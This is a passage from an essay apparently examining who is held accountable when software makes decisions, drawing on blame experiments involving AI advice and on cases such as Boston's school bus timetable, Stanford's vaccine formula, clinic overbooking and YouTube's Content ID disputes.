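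Both of these studies asked for opinions about invented cases. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, instead required people to give up points to punish someone. Their decision-makers could keep 100 points and leave a charity with nothing, or keep 60 and give it 40. Some first read advice, written by either a person or the language model GPT-4, that urged them to be selfish or generous. Then 633 Americans judged the choices. Each had 70 points and could spend up to 20 on punishment, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

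| What the selfish decision-maker had read | Points spent, human advice | Points spent, AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Advice to be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Selfish decision-makers who had read no advice received an average punishment of 5.41 points. Selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether a human or an AI had written it. The results rule out a difference between human and AI advice of more than about a third of a point in either direction. However, each person judged every combination, so some may have noticed the comparison and tried to be consistent.

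When Leib and colleagues asked people to divide responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser, people assigned slightly more to a human adviser than to an AI. On a scale where 100 meant the adviser was fully responsible, they gave a human who had recommended selfishness 37.8 and an AI that had done the same 35.7. The difference was apparently too small for them to be willing to spend money on it.

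These experiments gave conflicting results on whether taking advice reduces blame at all, but in all of them advice from software had roughly the same effect as advice from a person. Hiring a consultant would therefore probably protect an agency from blame about as well as using software.

### Sharing the work with an AI

Blame can even increase when an AI replaces a human colleague. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants, who read about a two-member bank team that had, for example, discriminated against loan applicants or lent customers more than they could repay. One member was always a human employee, and the other was either a second employee or an AI. The story didn't indicate which member had caused the problem.

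Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate responsibility, with higher scores assigning more of it to the employee. Scores were 7 to 14 points higher when the colleague was an AI, and the standardised effects ranged from small (0.24) to fairly large (0.71). The effects appeared when participants judged someone else and also when they imagined being the employee themselves, which is surprising because people usually prefer to blame somebody else.

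Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is that people see the AI as having little autonomy. In the study that tested this, perceived autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect. They also found no evidence that the employee took more blame because working with an AI had threatened his self-worth.

These studies weren't preregistered, and the slider may have produced some of the result. Anyone who thinks software can't be responsible for anything has to move the slider towards the employee, because the bank and the vendor aren't on it. The employee could be what some writers call a "moral crumple zone", meaning the nearest human, who takes the blame for a system he barely controlled. Participants weren't asked about the deployer, so the results don't show that it gets more blame.

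### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

An AI can't be a defendant or pay compensation, so people who blame one have to hold someone else responsible if the case goes to court. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that catalogued conditions for unaccountability, recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors to see whom they held responsible. Each juror judged two of four cases. In one of the four, an AI deleted a business's data. In another, an editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI, which leaked it.

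The jurors first divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company that provided the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. In this round, 36% of jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told the jurors that the AI wasn't a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

The researchers use "blame leakage" to mean that some of the AI's share later moves to the victim or the user. The amount they found depends on where they thought the blame should have gone. One juror in the manuscript case began with the shares in the first row below.

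| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second round, if the company took the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | n/a |
| Second round, if everyone's share grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | n/a |
| The juror's actual second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | n/a |

By either standard, this juror shifted blame to the victim and the user. The company ended up with less blame than it had at the start. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's own share of the fault, the award would fall from $90,000 to $75,000.

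Jurors blamed the AI in 97 sets of answers. By the first standard, the company should take the AI's whole share of the blame, and it took less than that in 71 sets (73%). By the proportional standard, the company took less than it should have in 26 of 95 sets (27%). The other two sets gave the AI all the fault, so the proportional standard can't be calculated for them.

The first standard is controversial. It makes sense if a company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee. But in two of the four cases, the researchers wrote the story so that the company did nothing to cause the harm, and a juror who then blamed the user may have been following the facts of the story. The proportional standard assumes only that removing the AI shouldn't change how much blame the others get relative to each other, so 27% is the safer figure.

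Leakage to the user may not be bad for the losing side either, because the blame might still reach the deployer. If a benefits agency buys a system from a vendor, the vendor is in roughly the position of the company in these cases, and the agency is closer to the user. Leakage to the victim is more worrying, but it was less common, occurring in 40 of the 97 sets of answers by the first standard and 13 of the 95 by the second.

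The victims in these stories had also made mistakes. The one who lost his data had ignored two emails recommending backups. A claimant whom software wrongly refuses may have done nothing comparable, so jurors would have less reason to blame her. There was also no comparison group of jurors who divided the fault without ever having the AI as an option. Jurors might have chosen the same second-round shares anyway, in which case offering them the AI first didn't disadvantage the victim.

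Some jurors did blame the company. One wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

### How the losers judge the decision

In most of these experiments, outsiders assign the blame, but Chugunova and Luhan (2022), in *Ruled by robots*, asked people who had just won or lost. They recruited 362 participants through the University of Hamburg, a few of whom acted as decision-makers. The rest earned tokens through luck in a coin toss, effort in counting zeros, and talent in solving a puzzle. The researchers then paired them up, and either a person or an algorithm decided how to redistribute each pair's tokens, with one partner gaining whatever the other lost.

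The algorithm used the answers of 506 people whom the researchers had asked what division would be fair. For example, if one partner had 100 tokens from the effort task and the other had none, the algorithm left the tokens where they were about 76% of the time and split them equally about 22% of the time.

Participants who could choose picked the algorithm about 63% of the time. That share hardly changed in some sessions where everyone knew which of two paintings the others preferred, which gave the human decision-maker a possible reason for favouritism. Fear of a biased human therefore doesn't explain the preference for the algorithm. People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to want a human, perhaps because they hoped a human would appreciate the work.

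After learning the result, participants rated their satisfaction with it and its fairness on seven-point scales. Losing tokens lowered satisfaction ratings by about half a point and fairness ratings by about 0.7. Chugunova and Luhan found no clear difference in losers' ratings between tokens taken by a person and tokens taken by the algorithm, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of a few tenths of a point. Participants overall were slightly more satisfied with human decisions, and those who experienced both kinds also rated the human ones about a quarter of a point fairer.

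Losing mattered less to participants than inconsistency. They tolerated an equal split, or no redistribution, even when they would have chosen differently. But if a decision followed no single principle, for instance by sharing out tokens earned by effort but not those won by luck, its fairness rating fell by almost 1.4 points. The algorithm made such decisions 12% of the time and people only 5%, because the algorithm handled each type of token separately. This inconsistency may explain part of the preference for human decisions, and a programmer could fix it.

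The ratings measure how people felt about the outcome, not whom they blamed. Participants couldn't punish anyone, and the researchers didn't ask them who was responsible for the algorithm. A worker could think a rota was fair and still want the employer to explain it, or think it was unfair and not know whom to ask.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what the software does, who judges, and what judging costs them. Only some involve a real conflict, where one party gains what another could have had.

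| Experiment | Role of the software | Who judges, and how | Real winner and loser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hüholt and Szech | Decides | The person delegating rates their own responsibility | Yes, when the donation was real, but neither group of children took part |
| Feier and colleagues | Decides | The affected person adjusts the chooser's pay | A real loser, but no winner |
| Judge surveys | Advises | Outsiders rate blame | No, invented case |
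| Leib and colleagues | Advises | Outsiders pay to punish | Yes, the decision-maker gains and a charity loses |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Shares the work | Outsiders, or people imagining themselves in the job, rate responsibility | No, invented case |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Causes or contributes to harm | Mock jurors divide fault | No, invented cases |
| Chugunova and Luhan | Decides | Winners and losers rate the outcome | Yes, but nobody can punish |

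The clearest sign that people are more lenient towards those who use machines comes from cases of full delegation. A judge who receives a risk score can still ignore it, so people have good reason to blame him for the result. Someone who delegates fully to an algorithm gives up control over each answer, so people may blame them less. But people could also blame them more for giving up control, as some respondents seem to have blamed the judge. Only one small experiment has tested punishment after full delegation, so it's hard to say which reaction is more common.

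The price of acting on a feeling also matters. Participants in Feier and colleagues' experiment could give a bonus at no cost to themselves, so a slight feeling may have been enough to make them generous. In Leib and colleagues' experiment, punishment was expensive, and a slight difference in perceived responsibility didn't lead to different punishments. Opinion surveys can detect weak feelings that nobody would act on. Such feelings may be enough to hurt a politician, but perhaps not to make a claimant spend months on an appeal.

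Advice reduced blame in one experiment but not in the judge surveys, perhaps because the kind of advice differed. Someone who reads a persuasive case for keeping the money has an excuse, since the advice tempted him. Weighing advice is part of a judge's job, so receiving it doesn't excuse a wrong decision.

Most of the experiments also name a human for participants to blame, such as the judge or the bank employee. The bank studies would probably have had a different result if the slider had included a third option for the bank itself. In Hamburg, participants who lost tokens to the algorithm had no such person to blame, and their ratings don't show whether they would have blamed the researchers who built it.

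The experiments can show only a limited amount about accountability, because the researchers told participants who had made the choice and gave many of them a way to respond. People whose posts a platform removes often have neither that information nor a way to respond. Even if they would blame the deployer as much as they would blame a human moderator, their blame has no effect unless they know who chose the threshold and can reach that person. Agency laundering works by withholding that information, so an experiment that supplies it can't test whether the tactic succeeds.

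### An experiment that would settle it

A better test would have a real winner, a real loser and a person in the deployer's position. Two participants could earn money for a shared pot, as in Hamburg. A third, the deployer, would learn how often each of two rules for dividing the pot makes someone lose, then choose between them. One rule might reward effort, and the other might narrow the gap between the two participants.

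Depending on the group, the deployer would apply the rule personally, have another participant apply it, let software apply it, or decide after reading the software's recommendation. The researchers would keep the divisions of money that losers faced the same in every group. Otherwise, losers could judge the software harshly because its decisions were inconsistent rather than because a machine made them.

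Every loser would know that a participant was running the process and would learn who or what had applied the rule. Only half would learn that this participant had chosen the rule. Any loser could then pay to reduce the participant's earnings. If losers who knew about the choice still punished the deployer less for using software, that would show that people are more lenient towards those who delegate to machines. If only losers who didn't know were more lenient, the deployer would be protected by hiding the choice, and disclosure should remove that protection.

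The experiment would need about 4,000 losers, with 500 in each of eight groups, one for each combination of the four arrangements and two kinds of message. Groups of that size would give the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference as big as the 4.43 units in Feier and colleagues' experiment, if each loser judged one deployer and the punishments varied as widely as they did there. Hüholt and Szech recruited more than 4,000 people, and one deployer's choice could apply to several pairs.

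A second round could test the deployers' motives. The researchers would tell new deployers how losers had reacted in the first round, then let them choose whether a person or the software applied the rule. If the software had reduced punishment and more deployers chose it after learning this, they would probably be using it to avoid blame.

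## Scheduling: whether the choice of loser can be traced to a person

In most of the blame experiments, participants knew who had made the choice, but someone who loses out in a real schedule has to find out. Schedules are a good place to look for who made the choice because buses, vaccine doses, appointment slots and decent shifts are limited, and somebody has to get what's left.

### Boston's school start times

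Boston's public schools start at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, so that one bus can serve up to three of them each morning. A 1990 policy was supposed to rotate schools through these slots every five years, but *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that nobody enforced it. By 2017, elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later, and poor teenagers were more likely than others to start very early.

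That year the school district ran a contest for software to plan bus routes and start times, and Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, a team from MIT, won. For every pair of schools S and S′, and every pair of possible start times t and t′, their model has a cost c(S, t, S′, t′), which is low when one bus can easily serve both schools. The transport cost of a whole timetable is roughly the sum over all pairs:

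Σ c(S, t<sub>S</sub>, S′, t<sub>S′</sub>)

Here t<sub>S</sub> is the start time of school S. There are far too many timetables to try them all, so the program starts with one. It picks some schools at random, finds better times for them while leaving the rest alone, and repeats this until it stops finding improvements. A district can add its other aims as further terms in the objective.

Boston's hand-drawn routes used 650 buses. The team's routes needed 530, and changing the start times as well could have cut that to 450. Parents mostly wanted a start between 8:00 and 8:30, but in the model, even a small gain in their satisfaction required many more buses.

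The district chose the goals, and few such choices about trade-offs are as clearly documented. It wanted high schools to start later, elementary schools to finish earlier, special-needs pupils to get priority and buses to cost less. The first half of an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review describes a presentation in which administrators told the Boston School Committee that these goals had taken precedence over others, including "minimizing overall change in the system". The committee approved the new policy unanimously in December 2017. The essay's second half, *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), describes how the plan failed.

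The timetable did well on the district's own goals. The share of secondary students starting after 8:00 would have risen from 27% to over 94%, and the share of elementary pupils leaving after 4:00 would have fallen from 33% to 15%, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). About 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00. But 84% of the 125 schools would have had to change their start times, and 17 of them would have started at least two hours earlier.

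WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) describes some of the losers. One elementary school would have sent its pupils home at 1:55 instead of 4:10. The Henderson School, which teaches children with serious medical needs alongside others, would have opened at 7:15 instead of 8:30. One family there needed almost two hours to get a three-year-old with a walker and a feeding tube out of the house. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile pupils, and parents couldn't understand why the Henderson didn't get one. On its website, the district suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but it didn't offer to rerun the scheduling program for a single school.

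More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and parents came to a committee meeting with signs reading "Families over algorithms". The local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, objected that parents in low-wage jobs would find it hardest to rearrange their days. Michelle Wu, then the city council president, said no school should have to move by more than an hour in a year, and threatened to vote against the schools' budget. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, at first called the policy sound. On 22 December he wrote, "I have decided not to implement the new start and end times", in a letter that the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke* printed in full.

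The same day, *The Boston Globe* published an opinion piece headlined "Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked". One of its two writers, Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab, later had second thoughts. He recounts in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the model's designers asked to meet him and showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all the protesters were white, compared with about 15% of families in the school system. Ito came to think that most people would have preferred the new timetable if they had understood its aims.

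That is a change of mind about whether the timetable was any good. It doesn't affect who was responsible for the timetable, and the two sides hardly disagreed about that. Sébastien Martin, one of the designers, said in MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools* that an algorithm "cannot choose your policy".

The district clearly chose to put other goals ahead of stability, but it's much less clear that anyone chose to let a single school move by more than two hours. Rejecting "minimizing overall change" didn't require accepting such a move, because a timetable could move every school by 50 minutes, a great deal of change overall, and still stay within Wu's one-hour limit. Ito says the designers could have added constraints to rule out outliers such as a 1:30 finish. The officials could also have asked for them.

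Withdrawing the new timetable also meant that the people disadvantaged by the old one stayed disadvantaged. The teachers' union welcomed the decision but pointed out that it was hard on schools that still finished after 4:10 and on families who had been pleased that high schools would start later. Chang had to explain himself to the people his timetable would have hurt, but nobody had to explain the old one, which was unfair because officials had left it alone for 27 years, not because of any software.

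Delarue and Martin later tried a different approach in San Francisco with Zhen Lian of Yale. Their earlier program had given officials a recommended timetable. The new one let district leaders look through thousands of nearly optimal timetables and see how each would affect bus costs, preferences and existing routines. The district changed the times of all 133 schools in 2021 and saves more than $5 million a year, according to *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that most of the elementary school families and staff who answered a survey approved.

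San Francisco's leaders had seen the alternatives, so they would find it hard to claim that a computer had picked the timetable. But the leaders' exploring the alternatives didn't necessarily give a parent who lost out any way to reopen the choice. The survey also doesn't show that the method made the difference, because San Francisco's timetable may have suited more people than Boston's.

### Stanford's vaccine queue

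In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California used a formula to decide which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of a COVID-19 vaccine. The formula selected seven of the more than 1,300 residents and fellows, doctors still in training, many of whom were treating COVID patients. ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reported that higher-ranking doctors with less risk of catching the virus from patients had gone ahead of them.

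A diagram of the formula leaked to the press. According to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020), employees earned points for:

- being under 25 or over 65
- having a job, or working in a department, where COVID was common
- having a job, or working in a department, where many tests came back positive
- having a job that accounted for a large share of the hospital's tests

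People had written these rules by hand, and the program didn't learn from data. The residents said they got zero points because they had no assigned "location", such as a particular nursing unit, according to Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020). Their age also counted against them.

Treating a blank location as no exposure was a malfunction that probably no one at Stanford would defend, whereas the points for age were a trade-off. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, explain that the designers had to choose between preventing deaths and preventing infections, and that the formula seems to have favoured preventing deaths.

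Age isn't enough even for that purpose. A person's risk of dying is the chance of catching the virus multiplied by the chance of dying once infected. Suppose the virus is 50 times as likely to kill an infected 68-year-old doctor as an infected 29-year-old resident. The older doctor should still go second if working from home makes him less than a fiftieth as likely as the resident to catch it. If he is a tenth as likely, he should go first, and the resident loses even though the formula has worked correctly. So correcting the location field might have let many more residents into the first round without removing the conflict.

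The residents protested on Friday 18 December. Tim Morrison, a director at the hospital, told them, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work." Later that day, Stanford's leaders wrote in an email to staff, "We take complete responsibility," and said they hadn't anticipated the outcome, according to Michigan Public's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020). One neurology resident had already objected to blaming the algorithm. She wrote that people had made it and reviewed its results several times, so whoever approved the decisions was responsible.

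The timing supports her. According to the chief residents, Stanford's leaders had known about the error since Tuesday and decided not to revise the list before Friday. In an email, the leaders admitted that they should have acted faster. Matthias's excuse that nobody could have foreseen the output might cover the leaders until Tuesday, but it's weak even for that period. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have asked staff to enter their job, age and level of training into the tool, and would quickly have seen how few residents it chose. Once the leaders knew about the error, sending out the vaccines anyway was an ordinary human decision.

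Morrison's remark resembles agency laundering, although he may have had no part in choosing the points and may just have been describing what went wrong. It also didn't deflect blame for long. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in medical algorithms, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that nobody should "hide behind 'an error in the algorithm'" when they had designed the algorithm themselves. His remark appears in *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*, Government Technology's reprint of the newspaper's article. Stanford wouldn't discuss the formula with the *Chronicle* and didn't answer NPR's request for an explanation. The residents got an apology from Stanford's leaders, but the public never learned who had decided how many points a year of age or a positive test was worth.

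They also got the vaccine. Stanford dropped the formula on the evening of the protest, and for a few hours anyone could queue until the doses ran out. One resident waited 90 minutes. A colleague in the middle of an intensive care shift presumably couldn't, so the queue put a new group on the losing side without any software. Stanford then set up a committee to oversee a revised plan and vaccinated more than 2,000 workers by the end of the weekend. The residents kept organising, and in 2022 over 81% of those voting chose to join a union. The union grew out of the vaccine protest, according to CIR-SEIU's *Frontline Stanford Doctors Overwhelmingly Win Union Vote*.

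A nearby hospital, UCSF Medical Center, had asked doctors, administrators and ethicists to set its priorities. They put everyone who worked in the riskiest areas into one group, including cleaners, and a lottery decided who got at least some of the first appointments. Just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated were nurses and residents. A computer could have applied the rule that everyone who works in these areas comes first, so the result doesn't show that people choose better than formulas. UCSF had a better rule, and its chief medical officer was willing to explain it to a reporter.

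### Double-booked patients

Unlike the residents, a patient in a clinic's waiting room usually can't see who was chosen ahead of them. Clinics lose money when patients don't turn up, so some use machine learning to predict who won't, and book two of those patients into the same slot. If both arrive, one has to wait.

In *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, Samorani gives the usual objective, which is to minimise a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime. In an invented example, a clinic has three slots and four patients, two of whom turn up 90% of the time and two 50% of the time.

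| Who shares a slot | Chance that someone has to wait | Average number of empty slots |
|---|---|---|
| The two 50% patients | 25% | 0.45 |
| One of each | 45% | 0.65 |
| The two 90% patients | 81% | 1.01 |

Putting the two less reliable patients together is better for the doctor and for patients as a group, so the first row is preferable whatever weights the clinic gives to waiting and idle time. But only those two patients have to wait. If one of them takes the morning off work and arrives on time, she still has an even chance of finding the other patient in the same slot, because a prediction about her was wrong that day.

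If Black patients have a higher predicted risk of missing appointments, they will get more than their share of overbooked slots. Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019) studied this effect in *Overbooked and Overlooked*. Black patients can wait 30% longer than others, according to INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher. The researchers then changed the objective so that it also minimised the racial gap in waiting times. *Overbooked and Overlooked* reports that this removed the gap completely in both simulated and real data, with no significant increase in the cost of the schedule.

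My toy clinic is too small to do that.

Mixing the pairs there raises the chance of someone waiting from 25% to 45%. A real clinic has many more patients and slots, and presumably many schedules that are about equally good overall but spread the waiting differently.

Leaving things as they are is harder to excuse because the remedy requires little sacrifice. Black patients can end up waiting longer without anyone having intended it. Whoever wrote the objective counted each minute of waiting but ignored which patient was waiting, so a fair schedule scored no better than an unfair one that was otherwise equal. BWHI (2019), the Black women's health organisation whose president co-wrote the study, points to the scheduling algorithms in electronic health records systems. There, a vendor may have written the objective and a clinic may have switched it on without checking waiting times by race.

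So the setting can in principle be traced to a person who chose it, but the study doesn't identify one, and no protest forced anyone to come forward. A patient who has waited 40 minutes will probably blame a slow doctor or a busy morning. Seeing the pattern requires the records of many patients, which the clinic holds.

### The price of a stable shift

Software that schedules a shop's staff can also have an objective that leaves something out. Suppose the software adds the wage bill to a penalty, w, for each change to a worker's usual hours, then picks the rota with the lowest total. A stable rota keeps everyone's hours the same but includes six paid hours a week when the shop is quiet, which cost $108 at $18 an hour. A variable rota avoids those quiet hours by making nine changes. The software will pick the variable rota whenever 9w is less than $108, which means whenever the employer values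 avoiding each change at less than $12.

If w is zero, the workers' stability never counts. A vendor might make zero the default and truthfully say that any customer can raise it, and the employer might truthfully say that it uses the standard settings. Each has made part of the choice, much as Cobbe and colleagues describe in other supply chains, but the employer is the one that can change w right away.

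Raising w might not help, however. If head office gives the shop a wage budget that is $50 too small for the stable rota, the manager can't use that rota at any value of w. The trade-off setting that matters is then the budget, which isn't in the software. A worker who complains to the shop manager may get one shift swapped by hand, but the manager has no power over the budget and may never have seen w. Davies's gate attendant was in the same position.

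Oregon requires large employers in retail, hospitality and food service to post rotas 14 days ahead and to pay extra for many later changes. This gives them a reason to avoid last-minute changes, whatever the software's default. The law does much less for a worker whose hours change every week with two weeks' notice, because she can plan around the rota but still can't make anyone justify it.

### Where an author could be found

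The type of software doesn't explain why only some losers could trace the decision to a person. Officials ended up answering for the result both in Boston, which used sophisticated optimisation, and at Stanford, which used a simple points table. Nobody answered for the clinics' objective, although it is simple enough to write in one line.

Visibility seems to matter more. Boston published its new times school by school, so thousands of parents learned on the same evening what they stood to lose. Stanford's residents worked alongside the people who had gone ahead of them. Both groups could cause trouble quickly, by threatening a budget vote or embarrassing a hospital in front of cameras. Patients in a waiting room have neither advantage, and workers with separate rotas may have little of either. These are only a few cases, and the first two are well known because people protested, so they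 probably make the people behind such decisions look easier to find than they usually are.

These cases give little support to the view that nobody can rightly be blamed. In Boston and at Stanford, officials could see who would lose before the schedule took effect. A clinic can compare waiting times by race whenever it likes. The view is more plausible for things that nobody decided, such as Boston's lack of a limit on how far one school's start time could move. Even there, officials had the list of new times and could have noticed the 17 schools before publishing it.

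The Stanford case offers some support for the view that deployers hide their responsibility, since residents heard about a faulty algorithm before an apology. The Boston case fits that view poorly, because Chang defended the policy as the district's own and then withdrew the timetable in his own name. Most of the talk about the algorithm came from the protesters, and Goodman calls the algorithm a scapegoat for the community's anger. People on the losing side can therefore direct attention away from officials even when no official encourages them to.

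The view that organisations decide whether anyone answers fits best, because what the losers got depended on whether someone with power over the setting had to listen to them, though being heard is different from being owed an answer. White families made up most of the crowd in the photograph that changed Ito's mind, and the researchers had found that schools with more disadvantaged pupils returned fewer responses to the survey about start times. A district that adjusts its timetable in response to complaints will hear most from the people who find it easiest to complain.

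## Content moderation: whether the losing side can find out and contest

Boston's parents had to protest to get a timetable reconsidered. Someone who loses out in a decision made by a social media platform's software can often appeal by pressing a button, but only if they know about the decision.

Rights holders can lose, as can the people who write posts and the people who report them. On music and video sites, the owner of a song or film loses when someone else uploads it and nobody notices.

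### One post, three possible results

Suppose a student in Lyon posts a video of police breaking up a demonstration. A man who appears in it reports it as illegal, and the platform's classifier scores it. The man has received an acknowledgement of his report, but the student has heard nothing yet. Neither learns the score or the threshold. The software then decides, and the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, determines what the platform must tell each of them.

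| Result | Main loser | What the student should learn | What the man should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | The student | That the video is gone, why, and how to object | What the platform decided |
| Demotion (the platform shows the video to fewer people) | The student | The same, though the video still looks normal to her | What the platform decided |
| No action | The man | Usually nothing | What the platform decided, and how to object |

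The explanation to the student, called a statement of reasons, has to include the restriction, the facts behind it, the law or house rule the platform relied on, and whether software found the post or made the decision. It doesn't have to include the threshold.

The platform must reply to the man because he reported the video as illegal. But in the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions enforced their own terms rather than the law, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). A person targeted by an abusive post who never reports it hears nothing from the platform.

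### Content ID, where the other side judges first

YouTube's Content ID settles conflicts between uploaders and rights holders. A rights holder that YouTube has approved supplies reference files, such as recordings of its songs, and chooses in advance what happens to any upload that matches. It can block the video, run advertisements on it and take the money, or only track its audience.

Suppose a cellist uploads her own performance of a Bach suite to YouTube. Bach's music is out of copyright, but YouTube's software mistakes her recording for one that a record label sells. The label has chosen to take the advertising money from videos that match its recordings, so it starts collecting hers, although nobody there has listened to her recording. YouTube decided how close a match has to be, the label decided what happens after a match, and the cellist had no say in either decision.

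She finds out about the claim and can dispute it, but her dispute goes to the label that made the claim. According to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, the claimant has 30 days to release the claim, uphold it or ask YouTube to remove the video, and the claim expires if the claimant doesn't reply. If the label upholds its claim, she can appeal, and the label has another seven days to respond.

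If the label still insists, it must then file a formal copyright removal request. A claim usually affects only the video, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, but a successful removal request puts a "strike" on her channel, and she can lose the channel after three strikes. If she contests the removal too, YouTube restores the video unless the label goes to court. By then the label has judged its own claim twice, and a court would be the first neutral party to judge it.

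The latest official counts, for 2025, come from TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*:

| Stage | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes that uploaders won | 67.42% |
| Appeals that uploaders won, after losing a dispute | 75% |
| Claims that reached the last stage before court | 10,698 |
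| Lawsuits | Fewer than 1% of those 10,698 |

Only 4,454 rights holders made all of these claims, and they chose to take the advertising money in over 90% of cases.

An uploader can win a dispute without anyone finding the claim wrong. Google's *Transparency Report* for late 2023 says that uploaders won because the claimant either released the claim or didn't answer in time, but it doesn't give separate figures for the two. YouTube chose to let uploaders win when the claimant misses the deadline. If it had chosen to uphold unanswered claims instead, many of these uploaders would have lost with the same videos and the same matches.

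### Why so few people dispute

A dispute rate of half a percent may mean that matching is accurate, but it could also mean that few uploaders dispute wrong claims. Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes in 2025. If those were the only wrong claims that year, one claim in 290 was wrong, and every affected uploader disputed the claim and won. If instead 5% of claims were wrong, or about 125 million, and uploaders successfully disputed one in 14 of them, YouTube would have published the same figures.

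People might not contest a claim because they don't care or because they are afraid. A video with 40 views earns nothing, so its owner loses nothing when a label takes the revenue. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues in a white paper that fear of the law and YouTube's dominance stop creators from challenging the system. EFF based its case studies on interviews with three long-time creators, too few to show how common this is.

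Uploaders appealed 9.9% of the removals requested through YouTube's public web form, nearly 20 times the rate for Content ID. Losing a video hurts more than losing its advertising money, so the gap could mean that many people put up with wrong claims when little is at stake. However, anyone can use the form, and YouTube's reviewers thought that more than 6% of the requests sent through it were probably false claims of ownership. Some of the gap may exist because more of the form's requests are invalid.

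For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert audited YouTube's Content ID by uploading several thousand private videos. It claimed 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have claimed. They found the technology advanced and blamed the errors mostly on YouTube's rules about who can use it. They attributed the wrongful claims to copyright trolls and found that major labels got better protection than independent ones. A small label can therefore also be on the losing side when Content ID misses its music, and it then has no claim to dispute.

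The audit shows that wrongful claims can be routine for some kinds of upload while the overall dispute rate stays tiny. It doesn't show that 45% of YouTube's 2.5 billion claims are wrong, since most of them may well concern songs that the claimant owns. To find out how many uploaders don't contest wrongful claims, YouTube could have independent lawyers check a random sample of undisputed claims.

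If the cellist wins, the label's claim on her video ends. Her win doesn't automatically remove the label's reference file, so another cellist could later get the same claim. YouTube sometimes withdraws access to Content ID, but the reason it gave in its 2025 report was that partners must show a continuing need for it, and it didn't mention how many disputes they had lost.

### Appealing to the platform

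For other kinds of moderation, the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to run a free complaints system. Both the student in Lyon and the man who reported her could use it for six months after the decision. The platform may not decide complaints by automation alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions.

For many people, an appeal is the first chance to reach a human. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and 94.1% of those removals involved no human review, according to Social Media Today.

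Users win these complaints quite often. The Commission counted 165 million appealed decisions in the Act's first two years, of which platforms reversed 30%, or almost 50 million. A newer tally, Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, uses the reports that platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Across all the very large platforms that disclosed results, including shops, the reversal rate was 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. The social media services varied a lot:

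| Service | Complaints, second half of 2025 | Wholly or partly reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Instagram | 8.7 million | 39.9% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Facebook | 6.6 million | 30.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing to a "self-graded error rate", but it covers only the decisions that people chose to contest. YouTube might also reverse fewer decisions than TikTok either because it makes fewer mistakes or because it is more reluctant to admit them, and the rate doesn't show which.

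Platforms may also stop handling complaints from people who keep sending obviously unfounded ones. YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for this in the same six months. Many of these suspensions may have been justified, but someone with a valid complaint could reasonably worry about being suspended too.

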